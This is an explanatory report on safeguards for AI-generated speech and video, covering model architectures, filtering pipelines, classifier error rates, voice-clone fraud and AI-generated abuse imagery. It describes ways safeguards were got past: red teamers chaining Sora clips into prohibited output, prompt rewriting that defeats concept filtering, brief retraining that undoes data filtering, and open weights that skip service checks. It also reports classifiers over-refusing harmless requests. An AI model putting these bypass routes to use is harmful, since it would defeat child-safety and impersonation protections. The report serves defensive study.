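# Safety measures for the audio and video outputs of multimodal AI models

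## How do AI models generate speech and video, and where can safety measures act?

Multimodal AI models handle more than text. Some hold spoken conversations, read scripts aloud in synthetic voices, or turn a typed sentence into a video with dialogue. Their developers try to keep harmful material out of the output, such as sexual content involving children and fake footage of real people. They filter the training data, train the model further after its initial training, and run separate programs, called classifiers, that check inputs and outputs. Many of these methods began with text chatbots. How well they work for audio and video depends largely on how the model generates its output, and particularly on whether that output exists as text, or as a finished file, before a person hears or sees it.

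### How sound becomes something a model can predict

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Recorded speech doesn't come divided into tokens. A digital recording is a list of numbers, with tens of thousands for each second of sound, and a second may hold only a few words. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, trained a small language model to predict these numbers directly, one at a time, and it produced babble. The model's context was limited to 2,048 numbers, which at 16,000 a second is 128 milliseconds, less than a single word. Generating ten seconds of sound took half an hour.

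AI models that generate speech usually rely on a neural audio codec, a pair of networks that compresses sound into a short series of tokens and then rebuilds the sound from them. The first network turns each brief slice of sound into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The codec replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and represents the slice by the entry's index, a single whole number. Because one codebook is too coarse, the codec subtracts the chosen entry from the vector, finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the process with further codebooks. Two codebooks of 1,024 entries each allow about a million combinations. This method is called residual vector quantization, and a language model can predict the resulting indices much as it predicts words.

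Mimi, a codec from Volhejn's research lab Kyutai, converts audio sampled 24,000 times a second into 12.5 frames a second of eight tokens each, according to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025). A second of speech therefore becomes 100 tokens. The first token in each frame encodes the meaning, roughly the words, and the other seven encode acoustic detail. Volhejn demonstrated this by keeping only the meaning tokens of a recording and having a model generate the rest again. The new versions had the same words in a completely different voice.

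A transcript keeps roughly the information in that first token and drops the rest, so a filter that reads only transcripts cannot detect who is speaking or in what tone. The same technique also led to voice cloning, the generation of new speech in a particular person's voice. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) credits VALL-E, an earlier speech generator, with showing that a model that predicts codec tokens can adapt to a speaker who was not in its training data.

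### Three kinds of voice system

The oldest design is a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software (TTS) reads it aloud. The first version of ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks. Delays add up along the chain to several seconds, and the text model never receives what the transcript leaves out, such as emotion, accent or a noise in the room.

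The chain is the most convenient design for safety filtering, though, because the reply exists as text before it becomes sound and an ordinary text filter can check it first. The text doesn't show which voice the last program will use, but the developer picks that voice separately and can restrict the choice. Developers still use chains, though a product's label is a poor guide to whether it contains one. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents a product of the voice company ElevenLabs as a "Speech to Speech" model, then describes it in a separate section as built on a cascaded architecture, which is the engineering term for a chain.

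In the stricter sense, a speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o was an early example. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's published report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds, about that of a person in conversation. This process may involve no text, so a developer has to create transcripts before it can use a text classifier. OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's, then ran its existing classifier on the transcripts. It acknowledged that this misses background noises, sound effects and cases where the model answers in an unexpected voice.

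GPT-4o still waited for the user to finish speaking. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can murmur agreement or stop when someone interrupts. Kyutai's Moshi was the first real-time full-duplex model built on a large language model. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in tokens for the user's sound and its own, predicts a piece of text, and then predicts the eight audio tokens that go with that text. Défossez and colleagues added this text stream, which they call an "Inner Monologue", because it made the speech more accurate and better formed.

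A filter can read a text stream that runs slightly ahead of the sound, but the text doesn't always match the speech. In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained Moshi to reason in its text stream, including mistakes and corrections that the user never hears, so the stream is no longer a transcript of the speech. They graded the model's answers by transcribing the sound and ignoring the internal text, on the grounds that the sound is what reaches the user. For the same reason, a safety check should examine the sound rather than rely on the text.

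Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-Live, the full-duplex system behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, have no turns, but parts of the company's safety infrastructure still expect them. A server therefore works out the turns from partial transcripts and timing, according to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026). The newest message stays provisional, and its wording, timing and even speaker can change as more sound arrives. A filter can act on this provisional text and make some mistakes about who said what, or wait for the settled version, by which time the user may already have heard the words. Other text is also available, because GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model in the background, and outside developers receive both transcripts and response text as standard, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1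 in the API* (2026).

### Video out of noise

Most of what follows on video draws on OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the company's first public video generator. Sora was a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to video clips and having it predict the clean versions. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise, which looks like television static, and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description, until a video remains.

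Doing this to every pixel of every frame would take far too much computing, so OpenAI first compressed videos into a smaller numerical form, called a latent space, and then cut that form into patches. Each patch covers a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time and works like a token in text. The model processes many frames together, which helps it keep a person looking the same when she leaves the view and returns. OpenAI also used software to write very detailed captions for the training material so the model would follow users' descriptions more closely.

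Sora's first version generated silent video. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes applying diffusion to both compressed audio and compressed video, which produces a clip with speech and sound effects. This process doesn't produce a script, so if a character speaks, the only text available is whatever dialogue the user typed. A developer who wants to check the words actually spoken has to transcribe the clip.

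Video is in one respect easier to check than conversation, because the frames are generated together and a finished clip exists before anyone watches it. OpenAI pointed out that generation takes some seconds anyway, which is enough time to run checks without a noticeable delay. This advantage may not last, as Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) presents a model that generates each frame of a computer interface while the user interacts with it, leaving no finished clip to inspect.

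Users can steer these generators with images and video as well as text. Sora could animate a still image, extend an existing video or fill in its missing frames. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* shows that the model can continue an earlier scene or build a shot between a first and a last frame that the user supplies. Users can also supply a picture or recording of a real person as a reference, which creates a risk of likeness theft. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), that model also accepts sound and can change what people say in an existing video, though the company has held back this speech editing for now.

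Each extra type of input a model accepts gives an attacker another place to start. Before releasing Sora, OpenAI hired outside testers, known as red teamers, to attack it. They would generate many clips, pick the most worrying one and use it as the starting point for the next clip. This led to prohibited content that no single prompt had produced.

### Where a measure can act on a request

Suppose that in December 2024 an adult user of Sora uploads a photograph of a friend and asks for a clip of her dancing on stage with a famous singer.

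Some measures had acted long before. OpenAI had filtered the training data, removing the most explicit and violent material and some hate symbols. After the main training run a developer can also carry out post-training, further training meant to shape how the model behaves. The clearest published examples come from voice: OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user asks it to identify someone by their voice. With image and video generators, developers can also try concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. (Google uses the term "post-training" more loosely. In its model cards it covers watermarks and filters, which sit outside the model altogether.)

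The next checks apply to the photograph. OpenAI used a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn to compare uploads with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and another classifier to estimate whether anyone in the picture was under 18. If so, OpenAI rejected the request. At launch, most users could not upload pictures of people, so they could not have used the friend's photograph. Refusing a request before the generator runs is called input blocking.

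OpenAI next screened the text prompt with lists of banned words, a general classifier, and a version of GPT that checked the photograph and prompt together, since a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can combine into a harmful request. A language model then rewrote the prompts that passed, adding detail to improve the video and removing the names of public figures. If the rewriting worked, the video would show the friend dancing with an unspecified singer.

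After the model generated a clip, output classifiers checked sampled frames, at two per second for child safety, and OpenAI blocked the video if they flagged it as unsafe. Clips that passed carried C2PA metadata, which is a signed record of how a file was made and with what tool, and by default a visible watermark. After that, OpenAI relied on user reports, automated monitoring and human reviewers, and it could remove videos and ban accounts.

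A spoken conversation passes through most of the same points, but only moments separate the output check from the listener hearing the speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation and can steer the model's answer, cut it off, play a spoken safety message, or end the call.

Only the data filtering and further training change the model itself, and the other measures are part of the service around it. If a developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download the model and run it without the upload checks, rewriting or output classifiers. They can also retrain it.

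### Counting a filter's mistakes

Developers usually report a classifier's recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and its precision, the share of blocked items that were harmful. OpenAI published the counts used to calculate both for Sora's under-18 classifier, which was meant to flag realistic images of children and allow everything else, including images of cartoon children.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
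|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,555 | 34 | 1,589 |
| All other images | 366 | 3,019 | 3,385 |

Recall is 1,555 out of 1,589, or 97.9%. Precision is 1,555 out of the 1,921 flagged images, or 80.9%. The 366 wrong flags are cases of over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests. They make up 10.8% of the images that should not have been flagged, and 323 of them were images of drawn or otherwise fictitious children. A request to animate a cartoon child would have been refused about three times in ten.

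Precision also depends on how common the harmful items are, so a figure measured in a test may not hold in real use. Nearly a third of these test images showed realistic children. If the share among real uploads were one in a hundred, and the classifier had the same false positive and false negative rates as in the test, only about 8% of the flagged images would show a realistic child.

Models that refuse requests themselves also refuse some harmless ones. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.82 in audio for not over-refusing, meaning it refused nearly one in five of the harmless requests.

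### The systems of late 2026

GPT-Live's rivals in voice include Eleven Realtime and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0. Grok Voice 3.0 is a real-time speech model that also runs voice control in Tesla cars and customer support for Starlink (GadgetBond, *xAI launches Grok Voice 3.0 with faster real-time AI conversations*, 2026). Google released its latest video model on 5 November, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announces that it can generate and edit 15-second clips. Runway's main video generator is Gen-4.5, introduced last December (Runway, 2025). Sound is now standard in the leading video models, and one model with published weights ranks among the top three for quality, according to *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

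Sora is missing from that list. Its second version added synchronized dialogue and sound effects in September 2025, but a notice now at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. OpenAI's cards for Sora are unusually detailed, with sample sizes, counts and error rates for individual filters. For Gemini Omni Flash, which people can use today, Google DeepMind mentions "advanced production filters" but gives no figure for how often they fail.

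## What harm can generated speech and video do that text cannot?

The risks specific to generated speech and video come from what a transcript leaves out. Voice assistants and chatbots share many other risks. For example, instructions for a crime are as dangerous written as spoken, and a text filter can find them in a transcript.

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) derived a taxonomy of audio risks from the safety policies of more than 20 platforms that carry audio, including Spotify, Zoom, WhatsApp, Discord and Twitch. They used a language model to help extract and sort the rules. Many rules concern words, such as bans on fraud and harassment. Others cover harmful sounds that aren't speech, imitation of a real person's voice, and harm that arises only when a certain voice says certain words. The researchers then used the taxonomy to build AudioSafetyBench, a test set of more than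 10,000 labelled clips in 17 languages.

The first three rows below follow that taxonomy, and the other three extend it to pictures, tone of voice and recordings that people treat as evidence.

| What carries the harm | Example | Would a transcript reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who seems to be speaking or shown | A cloned voice asks a relative for money | No. It gives the request but not whose voice made it |
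| Sounds without words | Screams, gunfire, sexual sounds | No |
| A voice and its words together | A child's voice with sexual content | Only the words, which may be allowed in an adult's voice |
| Images of sexual abuse or violence | A realistic video of child abuse | No, unless the dialogue gives it away |
| Tone and emotion | A false story told with great urgency | The story, but not the delivery |
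| False evidence of events | A fake recording of a politician taking a bribe | The words, but not that the recording is fake |

### Whose voice it seems to be

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording, using an ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month. The consultant was later fined $6 million and faced two dozen criminal charges, and the telephone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. A transcript would have shown the attempt to keep people from voting, but not the imitation of Biden's voice that gave the call its authority.

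Criminals also use generated speech and video to steal money. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) lists romance fraud, cryptocurrency scams and a case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Official fraud statistics probably undercount such cases because they depend on victims' reports, and a victim who doesn't realize the voice was generated will report an ordinary impersonation.

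Two studies tested how often listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people, using only each person's answers to two prompts. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about the voices of 100 public figures, using clones from a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. The table gives the share of "same person" answers, for the median listener in the first study and on average in the second.

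| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners also rejected nearly a third of the genuine pairs, probably because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different. They accepted the newer clones only ten percentage points less often than the genuine pairs, so the clones were more convincing than they first appear. In both studies, most listeners were hearing unfamiliar voices. Tang and Groh used public figures, but listeners still failed to name the first speaker in 78% of trials. People match familiar voices better than unfamiliar ones, so these figures may not hold for a parent who hears a clone of her own child.

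Listeners also do poorly when warned that a voice may be artificial. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds, whereas the Biden call lasted 40 seconds, so people may do somewhat better on an actual call than this experiment suggests.

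The largest experiment found a similar detection rate for the best voices. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on real speech and on fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 71% of all fakes but only 61% of those from commercial services. The game played the most obvious fakes less often, which lowers the overall figure, and its players had chosen to test themselves. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), put average detection of fake audio at 62%, but it combined only eight results.

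Two smaller studies help explain what misleads people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones could sound as real as human recordings to 50 listeners. They had removed breaths, hesitations and other noises from both the clones and the human recordings, so listeners had fewer cues than they would in a conversation. But those cues may not help much. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote "uh" and "um", pauses and repetitions into four scam scripts, then had both people and AI voices read them. Their 22 participants took these features as signs of a human speaker and classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. The study was too small to show that listeners do worse than chance, and it used stock voices rather than clones of people the listeners might know.

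Practice has done little to help people recognise AI voices. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who were told the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, and stopped improving at around twenty rounds. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up early. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers. A developer therefore can't count on listeners to catch what its own safeguards miss.

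### Sounds without words, and words in the wrong voice

A clip of a gunshot, a scream or someone breaking down a door may contain no speech, so a text filter has nothing to examine. Identifying the sound isn't enough to tell whether the clip is harmful, since a film may need a siren and a safety course may need the sound of a crash. Kang and colleagues included many harmless clips of such sounds in AudioSafetyBench, because a filter that blocked every alarming noise would be of little use.

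Combined harm is even harder to catch, because the voice and the words may each be acceptable alone. A child's voice can read a bedtime story, and some services allow adults to generate sexual dialogue, but no service should produce that dialogue in a child's voice. Likewise, a false claim about an election is more dangerous in a candidate's voice. Other combinations in AudioSafetyBench pair children's or celebrities' voices with material about self-harm, crime or terrorism. A filter has to recognize both the voice and the meaning of the words to catch these combinations, which is why Kang and colleagues' own filter, AudioGuard, analyzes the sound as well as a transcript.

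How often people generate such material is unclear. Kang and colleagues' benchmark includes only harmful clips that passed an ordinary transcript filter, so it shows that such clips exist but can't be used to estimate what share of harmful audio a transcript filter would miss in real use.

Developers test for these risks. Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI had red teamers look for child-like voices, impersonation and scams, among other problems, with the surrounding filters switched off. OpenAI reports that the model already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default. It put more work into sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, which show up at least partly in the words.

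### Images of sexual abuse and violence

The imagery in a generated video can itself be the harm. The clearest figures concern child sexual abuse and come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds this material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). Jacques (2026), *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, gives a slightly later count of 3,443. Of these, 65% were in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, which covers rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of the abuse videos not made with AI.

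IWF analysts confirmed 1,286 of the videos in the first half of 2025, and IWF (2025) describes all of them as so convincing that they must be treated as genuine footage under UK law.

The trend for still images is less regular. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 AI-generated still images for 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on that year. Images and videos together totalled 8,029, up 14% on 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Since almost none of the 2024 total was video, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third while videos multiplied. The number of still images has since risen again, and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That count excludes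 videos, so it doesn't show whether they have kept rising.

All these figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked. Better searching might explain some of an increase, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 13 videos to more than 3,400.

Many of the children shown in generated sexual images are real. According to the IWF's annual data report, offenders often train models on pictures of actual victims, and IWF analysts found subscription sites where users could generate new images of particular children, some of them clearly known victims of past abuse. Other targets may never have suffered abuse before someone altered an ordinary photograph. Unlike a written story, the altered image can look to a girl's classmates like a real photograph of her. Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves, and the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting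 nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

A transcript doesn't help a filter detect most of this material, and the prompt may not reveal what the user wants either. Realistic violence poses the same problem, because a video of a killing may contain no speech.

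### Tone, persuasion and emotional reliance

Speech also conveys emotion. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o partly because it thought such content might affect people more strongly when spoken than when written. Red teamers had a similar worry about conspiracy theories, especially if the model delivered them with feeling. But OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o provided little evidence about tone, because most scored only the words of its answers. The exceptions were tests that needed the sound itself, such as those for voice cloning.

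In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's political views by surveying more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Some heard a recorded political message from GPT-4o or from a person, and others had a conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured how much their stated party preference shifted. The AI recordings had 78% of the effect of the human recordings, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI recordings.

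On this basis OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from GPT-4o's voice as low, while it rated the model's text as medium. These ratings don't show that the text was more persuasive, because the two experiments used different political questions, measures of opinion and human competitors. The text experiment compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI text did no better overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over OpenAI's threshold for medium risk. Neither experiment gave the same message to some people in writing and to others aloud, which would be necessary to learn whether speech persuades more than text.

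The study is also more than two years old, and it tested a model that still waited for its turn to speak. Later work offers only indirect evidence. Listeners in a study by Lavan and colleagues rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some AI voices as more trustworthy, but ratings based on one sentence about rainbows are weak evidence that a voice could change someone's vote. OpenAI's card for GPT-Live reports no new persuasion experiment, and its list of severe risk categories no longer includes persuasion.

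A pleasant voice may also encourage people to become attached to an assistant. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together." It thought such relationships might comfort lonely people but could reduce their need for human company. To test GPT-Live, OpenAI scored its responses to real conversations that previous voice models had handled poorly. The main model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores measure how well the model responds in difficult cases, not how many users become dependent on it. A transcript can show a user's declarations of affection, but not how warm the model's voice sounds in reply.

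### Recordings as evidence

People tend to treat a recording of an event as proof, whereas they can doubt a written account because it is only someone's word. They therefore tend to trust a generated recording too, and its transcript may match that of a genuine recording word for word.

Once people know this, they may start to doubt genuine recordings too. Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players recognized fakes about as well as before (71.2%, compared with 72.9%), but their success with real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, so by 2026 they were calling more than a third of the real clips fake. Müller and Choong conclude that the loss of trust in authentic speech may be a greater danger than deception. Someone caught lying in a real recording could claim it was fake.

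The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The two games used different sets of recordings, and the real clips in the second may have been harder to recognize as real. People are also more suspicious when playing a game about spotting fakes than when listening to the news, although that was true in both years.

The evidence on how well people can tell real video from fake is mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite some experiments in which people did only slightly better than chance with clips of people talking, and a large experiment in which people judged political speeches correctly at least 80% of the time. It probably helped that viewers knew the politicians' faces and ways of speaking. A fake video of a private person gives viewers less to compare it with.

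Courts face a related problem when an expert compares a recording with a suspect's voice. Experts have traditionally considered only whether the speaker was the suspect or someone else. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* recommends that they also consider whether the voice is synthetic, wherever someone could plausibly have made a synthetic one, because a close match may now mean only that the voice-cloning software had a good sample of the suspect's speech.

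## What does filtering the training data achieve?

A generative model learns to imitate its training data, so the most direct way to keep something out of its output is to remove it from the data. Developers filter the data before the main training run, called pre-training. Filtering helps much more with some kinds of harm than with others, and the best evidence comes from experiments on still images, not video or speech.

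### The steps of a filtering pipeline

A filtering pipeline can start by looking for known child sexual abuse material. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of material that investigators have already identified. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA, is similar for pictures that look alike, so it can also find resized or compressed copies, but the developer has to decide how close a match must be. Neither kind can find abuse material that nobody has catalogued.

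Amazon used a loose threshold to flag possible child sexual abuse material in its training data. In 2025 it sent more than 1.1 million reports of such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received 1.5 million AI-related reports that year. By NCMEC's count, all other companies together sent a little over 12,000 reports of material found in training data. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon removed the files before training and said its threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives". Its reports didn't say where the files came from, so investigators could do nothing with them. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that newspapers and politicians wrongly took Amazon's reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images, when none of them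 concerned an AI-generated image.

Hash matching also exposed the best-known failure in this area. LAION-5B is a public collection of links to more than five billion captioned images, and parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with published weights. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the collection using both kinds of hash, classifiers, and similarity to images he had already matched. He found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reports a total of more than 3,000 suspected items, about a third of them confirmed, and says the collection returned in 2024 with thousands of links removed. Removing links does not change models already trained on the collection. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel's group therefore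 wanted download sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

Developers use classifiers for material that no hash list covers. The fullest public account is still OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes the filters for a 2022 image generator. OpenAI began with a few hundred examples and counterexamples of violent and sexual images. It then had people label images the classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms, and images similar to those the classifier had missed, which helped the classifier catch more. OpenAI set the final threshold to catch nearly everything, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed was harmless.

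To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content, but when asked for "a ceo" it drew almost only men. The filters had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by 6%, perhaps because the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often. OpenAI corrected this by giving extra weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed most heavily. If a kind of image was four times as common before filtering as after it, each remaining example counted four times. This reduced both changes to about 1%. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes that model's filter as an extension of this one, and Sora's filter extended both.

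Captions need their own check because a generator learns from pairs of words and pictures. Google's *Veo*, the technical report on Veo 3, gives an example from its testing of outputs. The words "image of a pig" and a video of a person from a marginalised group are each harmless, but together they are an insult. Google removes unsafe captions and personal information from its training data, but a filter that read only the captions would still miss a pairing like this one.

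The next step is to remove near-duplicates, mainly to stop the model from copying its training images. OpenAI found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced a training image exactly, and that these images nearly always had close duplicates in the data. Removing duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. When OpenAI repeated its test with 50,000 prompts, the new model copied no training images, and people slightly preferred its pictures. Removing duplicates also protects privacy, since a copied image may be somebody's personal photograph.

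Finally, some developers replace or supplement the original captions with synthetic ones. Google uses its Gemini models to describe each clip at several levels of detail, and counts this as a safety measure because it broadens the range of concepts the video model can represent. Google also worries that a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" could receive extreme gore. Training on precise captions may reduce this risk, since it should make the model better at producing only what the prompt describes.

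The table shows which of these steps appear in the developers' own reports. A dash means the report doesn't mention the step, though the developer may still carry it out.

| Step | GPT-4o (2024) | Sora (2024) | Veo 3 (2025) | Gemini Omni Flash (2026) | GPT-Live (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching of training data | – | – | – | – | – |
| Filtering of harmful content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
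| Removal of unsafe captions | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Removal of personal information | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Removal of near-duplicates | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Synthetic captions | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The first row shows that these reports are incomplete, because OpenAI and Google both told Bloomberg that they scan training data for abuse material and have reported what they found. The descriptions are also brief. Google DeepMind covers the filtering for Gemini Omni Flash in one sentence, which mentions "compliance, safety, and quality metrics" without saying what they are. Neither company says how much training data it removed for any of these five models, or gives a filter's recall or false-alarm rate. Four of the five models produce sound, but no report describes a filter that analyses the sound of a recording.

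### One billion clips

Suppose a developer has one billion clips and 0.1% of them, or one million, are explicit. A filter with 99% recall removes 990,000 of the explicit clips and leaves 10,000. If it also flags 1% of the harmless clips, it discards about 10 million of them, so about ten of every eleven discarded clips are harmless. The developer can tolerate losing 1% of its harmless data, provided the losses don't fall mainly on one subject, as they did with DALL·E 2.

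The 10,000 explicit clips that remain make up about one clip in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. Researchers can test whether the number or the share matters more. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same image generator on several datasets containing different amounts of unsafe material, including nudity, violence, hate and weapons. One dataset had 96,000 unsafe images mixed into about 8 million, and another had the same 96,000 mixed into 1 million. The model trained on the larger dataset produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the model trained on the smaller one. When the researchers kept the unsafe share at 1.2% and cut the dataset from 8 million images to 1 million, the result hardly changed. For a large dataset, then, a filter's recall matters more than the number of bad clips it leaves behind.

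These rates are high because 9,000 of the 10,000 test prompts were attempts to get unsafe images. With the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, however much unsafe material it had trained on. The next table shows results across all 10,000 prompts for the models trained on about 8 million images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
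|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. It worked best against nudity and sexual content, which a model must be trained on to generate. It made no consistent difference to hate or self-harm content, which depends more on context.

In the top row, a model whose training data contained no image flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images one time in six. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that their filter had missed some, so they removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of their data came from other AI image generators, so they also tried filtered images from the web, and the rate rose to 23.1%. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings helped most, lowering the rate to 9.6%. They conclude that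 the model probably assembles unsafe pictures from parts that were safe on their own. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and they relied on classifiers that disagreed about how many of the images were unsafe. The fully filtered model's rate was about twice as high by the strictest count as by the most lenient.

### Combining what was learned separately

Image generators can combine concepts they learned separately, so one trained on pictures of zebras and pictures of bicycles can generate a zebra on a bicycle. A generator trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may likewise be able to produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow these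 organisations' recommendations.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to test whether this works, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They began by comparing more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best detected 94% of the images with children in one dataset but also flagged 35% of the images without children. When they ran this filter on datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million images, it removed over a quarter of each but left an estimated 9,800 images of children in the first and 519,000 in the second.

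Next, the researchers trained image generators from scratch, with and without the filter. Experiments on abuse images would be illegal, so they tested a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. They paid people to judge whether each generated picture showed this combination, and measured how many attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then *n* attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

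With the filtered models, a user needed 12 attempts for the smaller dataset and 9 for the larger one. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of between 22% and 24% for each picture. A program that rewrote the prompts automatically reduced the number of attempts to 9 and 7. The filter did clearly make the children look much older, about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8. That would help little in practice, since sexual images of a 15-year-old are also abuse material.

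Anyone who could alter the model could undo most of the effect of filtering. Creţu and colleagues retrained the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. After that, a user needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model, and the children in the outputs looked about 10 or 11.

The filter had left many children in the data, so the researchers also tested a case of perfect filtering. They chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after one version of Stable Diffusion was trained and so could not have been in its data. No prompt they tried produced it. After they retrained the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

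Removing children had side effects too. Models trained on the larger dataset became worse at drawing playgrounds, and the mothers they drew looked older.

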